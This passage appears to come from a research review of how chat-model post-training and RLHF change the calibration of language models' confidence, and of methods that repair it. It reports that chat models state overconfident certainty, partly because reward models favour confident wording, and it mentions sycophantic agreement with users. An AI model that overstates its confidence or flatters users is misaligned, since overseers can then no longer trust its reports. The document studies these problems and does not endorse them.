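In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues instead tested free-form answers, using sampled confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and chat versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected for difficulty). Each prompt began with five solved examples, which set the style of the answer: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. The researchers then sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

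Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered directly, and they were as well calibrated in full sentences as in single words. Model size made no visible difference to calibration. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got far fewer answers right. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that larger base models were better calibrated.

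Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 90% of the time can be at most 10 points too confident on average, while one that is right 40% of the time can be up to 60 points too confident. Among the overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond this limit. A newer chat model may therefore have a lower ECE than an older one only because it makes fewer mistakes, and its ECE could rise again on harder questions.

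Chain of thought made base models underconfident on both mathematics sets. They were well calibrated on the same questions when they answered at once, so the subject was not the cause. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but many chains of reasoning ended in a different answer, so the most common answer's share of the samples was well below its probability of being correct. An overseer who relied on that share would review too many answers. Chat models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

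The researchers also tested their explanation for the difference. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. Predictions were worst in the chain-of-thought runs and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. These results fit the explanation, but they come from fifteen data points covering one model family and one set of questions.

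### Separating the training from the chat format

Chat models receive messages in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Base models have no such template, so comparing the two can confuse the effect of post-training with that of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates these effects by testing six pairs of open-weight models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. It measures confidence from the probabilities of the option letters.

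| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, with template | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
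| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68% | 73% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that training increased ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template by a further 2.7. Average ECE more than tripled. The template accounts for about a sixth of the total increase, but about half for the smaller Llama model.

Each of the six chat models was more accurate than its base model but had a worse Brier score. The average score rose from 0.153 to 0.232. For someone who uses the probabilities without adjusting them, the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy in every pair.

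The paper's ECE and Brier scores probably cover only each model's top answer, although the paper describes them as covering the probabilities of all four options, as in the GPT-4 comparison. The smaller Gemma chat model answers 58% of questions correctly and has a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, the mean squared error over four probabilities that sum to one cannot exceed about 0.32. The reported score is almost exactly the model's share of wrong answers, 42%, which is what it would score if it gave nearly 100% to its chosen answer every time and only that answer were counted. If the scores do cover only top answers, both Gemma chat models and the smaller Qwen chat model were close to the worst ECE possible at their level of accuracy. The ECE figures are also not comparable with GPT-4's 0.074, because including the three other options halves the highest ECE that an always-certain model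 can reach.

### Higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

To find out why the template matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each chat model an MMLU question with a proposed answer and asked for its confidence in that answer. The proposed answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options of every question in both positions and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

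All six models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own, whichever way the researchers asked. The average increase was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The increase varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 for the larger Qwen model.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was higher in both versions, between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant.

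Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This is partly reasonable in ordinary use, because these chat models' chosen answers are right 73% of the time on average, while a random option is right 25% of the time. But the researchers put every option into the assistant's message, so three out of four answers attributed to the model were wrong, and three out of four were ones it would not have chosen. The wording also differed slightly, since the prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The experiment clearly shows that attributing an answer to the model raises its confidence, but it probably exaggerates how much this harms calibration in ordinary use.

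The other tests, on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, are closer to ordinary use because each question came with a single proposed answer instead of a list of options. Presenting the answer as the model's own raised ECE by an average of 6 to 18 points, depending on the question set and the way of asking. It also raised the ECE of GPT-5.2, a closed model, by 8 to 11 points on multiple-choice MMLU.

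They therefore propose pasting the chat model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there, which requires no retraining or access to the model's weights. The next table gives the average ECE on MMLU for the six models. Its figures cannot be compared with those in the previous table because they cover all four options, and the confidence in those options need not sum to 100%.

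| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Base model | Chat model, answer as its own | Chat model, answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

With P(True), the remedy closes about half the calibration gap between the chat and base models. With percentages it closes most of the gap, and with phrases the chat models end up better calibrated than the base models.

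The remedy looks less effective when judged by Brier scores. Someone who knew nothing and gave 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even with the remedy, the chat models average 0.208 with P(True) and 0.352 with percentages, both worse. With phrases they average 0.181, but only because two Qwen models do very well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear separation between the confidence given to right answers and to wrong ones. The remedy removes much unwarranted confidence, but the confidence the models still report is often a poor guide to which answers to check.

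Chat models are prone to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which would raise their confidence in an answer that came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can make this habit worse. The own-answer effect was stronger in these experiments, but the user's message only proposed the answer. A message that argued for the answer could have a different result, so anyone using the remedy should keep the wording neutral.

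### Reading a base model and asking it

Token probabilities are a much better guide to a base model's confidence than asking the model to state it. In the last table, the six base models had an average ECE of 0.096 when the researchers read the probability of the token "True", and 0.393 when they asked the same models for a percentage about the same answers. Asking for phrases was little better than asking for percentages.

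The Brier scores show the same pattern. With stated percentages, five of the six base models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for giving every option 25%. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception at 0.141, but even it did better with P(True), at 0.099.

A likely reason is that few documents contain a quiz answer followed by an accurate percentage, so the number a base model writes mostly reflects the numbers people tend to write in such places. The prompts also contained no solved examples, and a base model given several well-chosen ones might do better.

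A low ECE does not guarantee that a base model's confidence is informative. With P(True), the smaller Gemma base model had the lowest ECE of the six, 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, no better than giving every option 25%. Its confidence was nearly perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same ECE, 0.027, but a much lower Brier score, which means that its confidence did distinguish them. The user reads the same token in the same way for both models, so only a test on labelled questions would reveal the difference.

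### Evidence that complicates the comparison

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models' stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, twice as high as with P(True). By contrast, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which they cite, found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because asking a model about every option is a much harsher test than asking only about the answer it chose. Suppose a chat model says "90%" for any answer it is shown, and picks the right option 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20 if researchers ask only about its picks, but 0.65 if they ask about all four options, because only one in four is right. Users who ask a chat model to rate several candidate answers, rather than just its own, are in the second situation and should expect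 the percentages to be far too high.

A poorly calibrated model can also still discriminate between right and wrong answers. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) report that chat models' right answers tend to have higher token probabilities than their wrong ones, even when nearly all the probabilities are too high. An overseer who only needs to decide which answers to check first can rank them by these probabilities without consulting the base model. However, estimating confidence by sampling loses this ranking when the probabilities are extreme. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99.9% and its answer to another 99.99%, it will usually repeat each answer in all of fifty draws, so the difference is visible only in the token probabilities.

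The size of the loss also depends on the measure of uncertainty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It computed many measures from the token probabilities. Some used the probability of the top answer, and others used entropy, which rises as a model spreads its probability over more tokens.

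One question set contains about 420 general-knowledge questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. On the multiple-choice version, post-training made calibration worse on many of the measures, but every model still had at least one measure with an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less. The probability of the chosen option was the least consistent measure. It was well calibrated for most models but very badly calibrated for the post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models. On the open-ended version, calibration was generally good, and some measures improved after post-training.

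These open-ended results are weaker evidence against a calibration loss than they appear. Moore and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1, then treat one minus the result as confidence. That number is not the probability that the answer is right, so a change in its ECE may reflect a change of scale more than a change in calibration. They also average over the tokens of an answer, which mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid both problems by grouping open-ended answers by meaning, and they find many chat models overconfident. The multiple-choice results for the probability of the chosen option are easier to compare with other work, and they suggest that the calibration loss varies sharply between model families.

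Accuracy results also differ between the comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training and the template together raised accuracy by about 5 points in the six pairs they tested. OpenAI found no difference on multiple-choice exam questions. Moore and colleagues found no consistent advantage for post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and a significant drop in accuracy on open-ended ones. The prompts may explain part of this disagreement. Moore and colleagues gave every model two solved examples, which show a base model what kind of answer should come next, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave none. Some of the apparent gain from post-training may therefore come from following the answer format better.

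Post-training can make a model much more accurate on questions where a popular belief is false. OpenAI reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. However, the company did not check whether the post-training data contained the test questions.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning does harm by itself

Most released chat models have been through several kinds of post-training, so comparing them with their base models cannot show which stage worsened calibration. Zhu and colleagues measured each stage, attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning, and found no further harm from RLHF. Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated,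 and the other two were better calibrated.

The two studies used different models, data and questions, and they measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of single tokens, which can change when a model merely learns a new style. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the meaning of whole answers, so changes in wording alone don't affect their results. A model could therefore lose calibration on the first measure and keep it on the second.

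Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the data and the amount of training also matter. They attribute the greater harm from Alpaca to its lack of variety, since an OpenAI model expanded it from only 175 starting tasks. Longer training worsened calibration in almost every run. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, calibration was better than with full fine-tuning and barely changed between epochs. One would expect these results if supervised fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards those of a small dataset. The harm would then depend on how much the test questions differ from that dataset and how closely the model fits it.

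The finding that RLHF did no further harm to calibration is harder to generalise. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA again for this stage, which may have limited the harm. They also started from the Alpaca-tuned model, which was already miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison covers only one model family and one recipe for each stage. It also applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show what DPO would do to a base model directly.

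*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) offers some support for the view that supervised fine-tuning need not harm calibration. It tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which take images as well as text, on questions about pictures before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more of the question sets than it worsened. However, the LLaVA models are an imperfect test because they build on Vicuna, a language model that had already been trained for chat, so the "before" version was not a base model in the sense used here.

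Supervised fine-tuning can therefore damage calibration, but it does not always do so, and the damage appears to be smaller when the data are varied and the training is light. The evidence that preference fine-tuning damages calibration is more consistent with the theory, but it includes only one stage-by-stage comparison, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

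## What training experiments show about causes and repairs

Comparing finished models shows that post-training tends to worsen calibration, but rarely shows which step is responsible. To find out, researchers have changed one part of training at a time. Some of the overconfidence comes from reward models that score confident answers higher, and some from the arithmetic of a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Several repairs bring ECE down to a few percentage points on questions like those used to fit them. They are less reliable on other questions, and a lower ECE does not always mean that the model's confidence has become more informative.

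### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In RLHF, a reward model rates responses in place of human raters. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate responses higher simply for expressing confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a public test set, added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response. When two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models rated the one with the higher score better, whether it was a preferred or a rejected response. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response had the low one, the reward models rated the rejected response higher much more often than they did without scores. A language model trained with such a reward model gets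 a higher reward for stating high confidence, whatever its answer.

Reward models can also discourage hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model scored plain answers highest (4.0), answers with an emphatic phrase of certainty lower (0.8) and hedged answers lowest (−1.9). Scoring plain answers above emphatic ones would do little to reduce reliance, because people relied on plain answers 86% of the time and emphatic ones 89%, compared with 10% for hedged answers. Language models still chose emphatic phrases over hedges at the maximum sampling temperature, so a repair for token probabilities may not repair the wording.

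The effect on the trained models is less clear than the bias itself. Leng and colleagues applied PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, to supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They conclude that PPO worsened the calibration of the models' stated confidence. When the models answered directly, Mistral's ECE rose on five of six question sets, though by less than 0.02 on each, while Llama's fell on four of the six. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, Llama's average confidence rose from about 93% to 94% while its accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points, so the gap between them narrowed.

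Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the answer by itself, and then adjusts it:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model wrote 90% and loses 0.8 if it wrote 10%. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs are reversed.

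Compared with ordinary PPO, this adjustment lowered Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 on CommonsenseQA with direct answers, and from 0.26 to 0.15 on GSM8K with chain of thought. Discrimination hardly changed, with AUROC staying at 0.58 on CommonsenseQA and rising from 0.52 to 0.56 on GSM8K. The formula may be partly responsible. It is linear in $s$, so a model does best by writing 100% when it expects an above-average reward and 0% when it expects a below-average one, even if its chance of being right is 70%. The formula also uses the reward model's score for an answer to measure whether the answer is right.

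### Probability that piles up on one option

Reward models' bias toward high confidence scores can explain inflated stated confidence, but token probabilities inflate as well. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports that the average confidence of Gemma 3 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from around 40% in the base models to over 90% in the released chat models, without a matching gain in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while its accuracy fell from 42% to 40%.

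Xiao and colleagues attribute such changes to preference collapse, in which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They call the loss of calibration universal across models and alignment methods, but they chose their four test models because each was badly calibrated after RLHF or DPO. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model partly because its calibration was decent. Because of this selection, their results show how severe the loss can be but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

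### How GRPO rewards overconfidence about chance outcomes

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence, even when the reward is sound. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for training reasoning models, draws several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. It also divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division pushes forecasts of chance events towards 0% or 100%.

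Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a group of forecasts is split evenly between 70% and 90%. The reward is minus the squared error, so the honest forecast of 70% should score higher on average.

| | Event happens (70% of cases) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for writing 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
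| 90% forecast's reward minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the 90% forecast wins more often than it loses, but its losses are four times as large as its wins, so it does worse than average and training makes it rarer. The division makes every win and loss the same size, so only their frequency matters, and training makes the 90% forecast more common. If the group later consists of 90% and 99% forecasts, training favours 99% for the same reason.

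For larger groups with varied forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for how strongly GRPO reinforces a forecast $\hat p$ when the true chance is $p$:

$$\frac{p\,[r(\hat p, 1) - \mu_1]}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,[r(\hat p, 0) - \mu_0]}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $r(\hat p, 1)$ is the reward if the event happens, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The terms with 0 are the same quantities if the event does not happen. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the two standard deviations are equal and dividing by them introduces no bias. Once the forecasts gather above 50%, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The model's forecasts then become more extreme, which widens the gap between the standard deviations and increases the bias further.

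One experiment compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a second trained model to estimate the expected reward, and with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All three used the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% where the rate was below 50% and to 99% where it was above. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO and RLOO.

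The second experiment used real laboratory data to train Qwen3 4B to predict the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. GRPO ended with an ECE of 0.29, while PPO and RLOO both ended with 0.04. GRPO without the division also reached 0.04, so that step explains the difference. The forecasts were about equally accurate when rounded to yes or no (67% to 68%), but GRPO's AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.72, because forecasts crowded at the extremes are harder to rank.

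The result shows that a proper scoring rule protects calibration only if the training algorithm preserves the sizes of the rewards. It concerns probabilities that a model writes about uncertain events. It does not show that GRPO's division made mathematics models overconfident, because the reward in mathematics training usually depends on a fixed answer and not on confidence.

### Fitting a temperature, or retraining on labelled answers

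The easiest repair, temperature scaling, leaves the trained model unchanged. A single temperature largely restored calibration in the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested. They also mention earlier tests of gender bias in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that RLHF sharpened the base model's probabilities without rearranging them much.

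But the amount of sharpening can vary from token to token. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fit a small add-on that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal features in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three language benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues instead change the model. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the chat model for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to predict the letter of the right answer. They had designed an extra term that penalises calibration error, but it made little difference in this version, so they report results without it. This version is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the log loss, the same proper scoring rule that calibrates base models during pretraining. When they trained on the calibration term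 alone, the model learned to guess, with an ECE close to zero and an accuracy of 25%.

A variant that also trains the model to predict the text of the questions raised the Llama-based model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on test questions from the training sources. On science questions from another source, the variant and the simpler version both scored 80%, so much of the gain seems specific to the training sources. Xiao and colleagues explain the variant's higher ECE with a "non-calibratable regime", in which a model is too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. They define the regime's boundary as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE, which makes the claim true by definition without establishing where the boundary lies for any real model.

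In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose CALM, a repair intended to work on unfamiliar questions. CALM is a bilevel optimisation, meaning one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model with the log loss, after giving every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and shift. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and shifts that spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on a separate set of questions, without using their answers. Solving the inner problem completely after every outer step would take too much computation, so CALM takes a few fine-tuning steps to estimate how far the model is from its best fit. It then moves in a direction that spreads the probabilities and, where necessary, restores the fit.

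Both papers tested the same four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the unrepaired models had an average ECE of 0.174 on questions from the same sources as the fitting data and 0.118 on the new science questions. Jin and colleagues used Alpaca's general instructions as fitting data and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where the unrepaired average was 0.171. The table gives the averages after each repair.

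| | Xiao and colleagues: same sources | Xiao and colleagues: new science questions | Jin and colleagues: same sources | Jin and colleagues: fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.170 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.241 | 0.183 |
| CALM | not tested | not tested | 0.138 | 0.078 |

Fitting a temperature on multiple-choice questions always improved calibration, even when the test questions came from a different source. Fitting it on Alpaca's free-form text brought no improvement on average. It nearly halved one model's ECE but raised the Llama-based model's from 0.178 to 0.251. These results are compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' success with a single temperature. A fitted temperature can carry over to similar tasks, but one fitted on free-form text is unsafe to use on option letters.

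Results for calibration-aware fine-tuning conflict. It was the best repair in the original paper, but when Jin and colleagues reran it, it left an ECE of about 0.24 on every model. Four of the five researchers on the rerun had also worked on the original paper, but the training setups differed in batch size and other settings. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions can easily cause overfitting, which makes a model overconfident, so the method probably depends on stopping at the right moment. It is therefore worth checking ECE on held-out questions during training.

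CALM did best after training on Alpaca, but the Mistral model's accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell from 60% to 52%, and the Llama-based model lost almost 6 points on a set of five general benchmarks. When matched questions were available, plain temperature scaling had a lower ECE on all four models. Nothing in CALM indicates when the probabilities have been spread far enough, because its outer objective always rewards more spread. Jin and colleagues chose each method's settings by ECE, which requires labelled answers to measure, and accepted any accuracy above 80% of the original. In a test on open-ended questions that used one trivia set for training and another for testing, the improvement was smaller, and the average error fell from 0.085 to 0.067.

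### Using the base model to repair the chat model

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the base model's probabilities. The user runs the base and chat models on unlabelled questions, keeps only those where the models choose the same option, and finds the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by KL divergence.

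The questions on which the models disagree would spoil the fit. Suppose the chat model gives 97% to option B and 1% to each of the others, while the base model gives B 20%, C 60%, and A and D 10% each. A temperature cannot change the order of the chat model's options, so B can never fall below 25%. The closest match to the base model is therefore an infinite temperature, which gives every option 25%. But the base model's 20% reflects its own belief in B. If post-training taught the chat model something, B may well be right most of the time, and a few such questions can pull the fitted temperature up for all the others. (Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share. This goes too far: if the chat model rates the base model's favourite a close second, a finite temperature fits better.)

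A chat model that exactly copied a calibrated base model's confidence would still be miscalibrated if the two differed in accuracy. If they disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the chat model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%, the chat model would be 0.2 × 30 = 6 points underconfident on average.

Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the method lowered the average ECE of the Gemma 3 12B chat model from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labelled answers reached 0.098, so here the base model's probabilities replaced the labels without worsening calibration. The method can also use a different model's base version. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, Luo and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. The method can therefore be used on closed models whose developers never released a base version, if the service returns log-probabilities.

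Agreement between two models is itself evidence that an answer is right, so the base model's 70% may still be too low on the questions that the method keeps. The method also applies the fitted temperature to questions where the models disagree, which it did not use for fitting. These errors shift confidence in opposite directions, and only a test on labelled questions can show whether they cancel.

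Hu and colleagues use the base model more directly, by averaging its weights with the chat model's. This requires no training or labels. The next table shows some of their results for Gemma 3 12B. The instruction-following test measures whether responses obey explicit requests, such as a minimum length, and a higher safety score means less toxic text.

| Share of the chat model in the average | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following | Safety score |
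|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42% | 0.02 | 19% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.27 | 48% | 43 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 0.43 | 76% | 58 |
| 1 (chat model) | 40% | 0.53 | 77% | 86 |

An equal mixture answers more questions correctly than either of the models it combines and regains about half the lost calibration, but it follows instructions much less well and loses the whole safety gain. Mixing in only a tenth of the base model preserves instruction following but loses two thirds of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. But in their results for Qwen2.5 7B, every mixture scored slightly lower on the safety test than the base model (between 57.8 and 59.3, against 60.3).

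Calibration results were better for Llama 3.1 8B. A mixture with a 0.7 share of the chat model had an ECE of 0.065 on GPQA instead of 0.320, and its accuracy was 33%, compared with 29% for the chat model and 31.5% for the base model. An overseer who only wants a confidence figure could avoid the loss of safety by keeping the original chat model for the answers and using the mixture to score them.

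### Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

Reinforcement learning need not ignore confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer, and write its confidence $q$ as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model does best to write its honest confidence. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to give its most likely answer.

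This would fail if the log loss replaced the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 for accuracy minus 0.61 in log loss, or −0.31. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is exactly 0, which is higher. With the Brier score, the expected reward is 0.09 for the honest answer and 0 for the deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scoring rules also work if the accuracy reward is large enough.

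They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks models to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
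|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probability of the answer | 63% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training plus a separate classifier | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

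The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and had the lowest ECE on both tests. The separate classifier, a second language model that judges the first one's answers, came close on HotpotQA but was worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on the other sets. In a second experiment on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with ordinary training.

On HotpotQA, the model given ordinary training had an ECE of 0.37, which equals its share of wrong answers, so it was stating close to 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was lower than the base model's there because it was right much more often. On the other sets, where its accuracy barely changed, its ECE rose. The model trained with the combined reward had a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would score about 0.235, so the combined-reward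 model's stated confidences are only moderately informative.

Later papers find that the written confidence numbers vary too little. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that under this reward a model's confidence stays on a few high values. Wrong answers then rarely appear with low numbers, so training has few chances to reinforce that combination. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand to teach the model to use a wider range of numbers improved the Brier score and AUROC under two other calibration rewards. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds the same clustering on programming tasks, with right and wrong answers sharing the same few values.

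*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes poor calibration to scoring each confidence separately. Each answer is either right or wrong, so each reward pushes the confidence towards 1 or 0. In theory, these pushes balance at the rate of correct answers over many similar questions, but the paper reports that in practice the confidences polarise and generalise poorly. It proposes an additional reward that takes other questions into account.

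Training on outcomes can also help agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested stated confidence in three environments. Before training, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.46 and 0.58, and the average entropy of the agent's tokens predicted success better. After training on whether each attempt had succeeded, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.68 and 0.85, above that of token entropy in every environment. Part of the improvement came from information about how far along the attempt was, but most of it remained after the researchers corrected for the number of steps and output length. Developers can train forecasters in the same way, on questions about events whose outcomes are already known.

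### Is the information lost or only rescaled?

Low ECE after temperature scaling does not prove that post-training only stretched the base model's probabilities and left all their information intact. On a test with two options per question, a chat model might give 99% to its answers on one half, where it is right 70% of the time, and 99.99% on the other half, where it is right 85% of the time. A temperature of 5.4 turns these into 70% and 85%. Another chat model could be equally accurate but give 99.9% to every answer, which a temperature of about 5.6 turns into 77.5%. Both models now have an ECE of zero, but only the first model's probabilities can still be used to tell which half of the test needs more checking. AUROC or the Brier score is needed to distinguish the two models.

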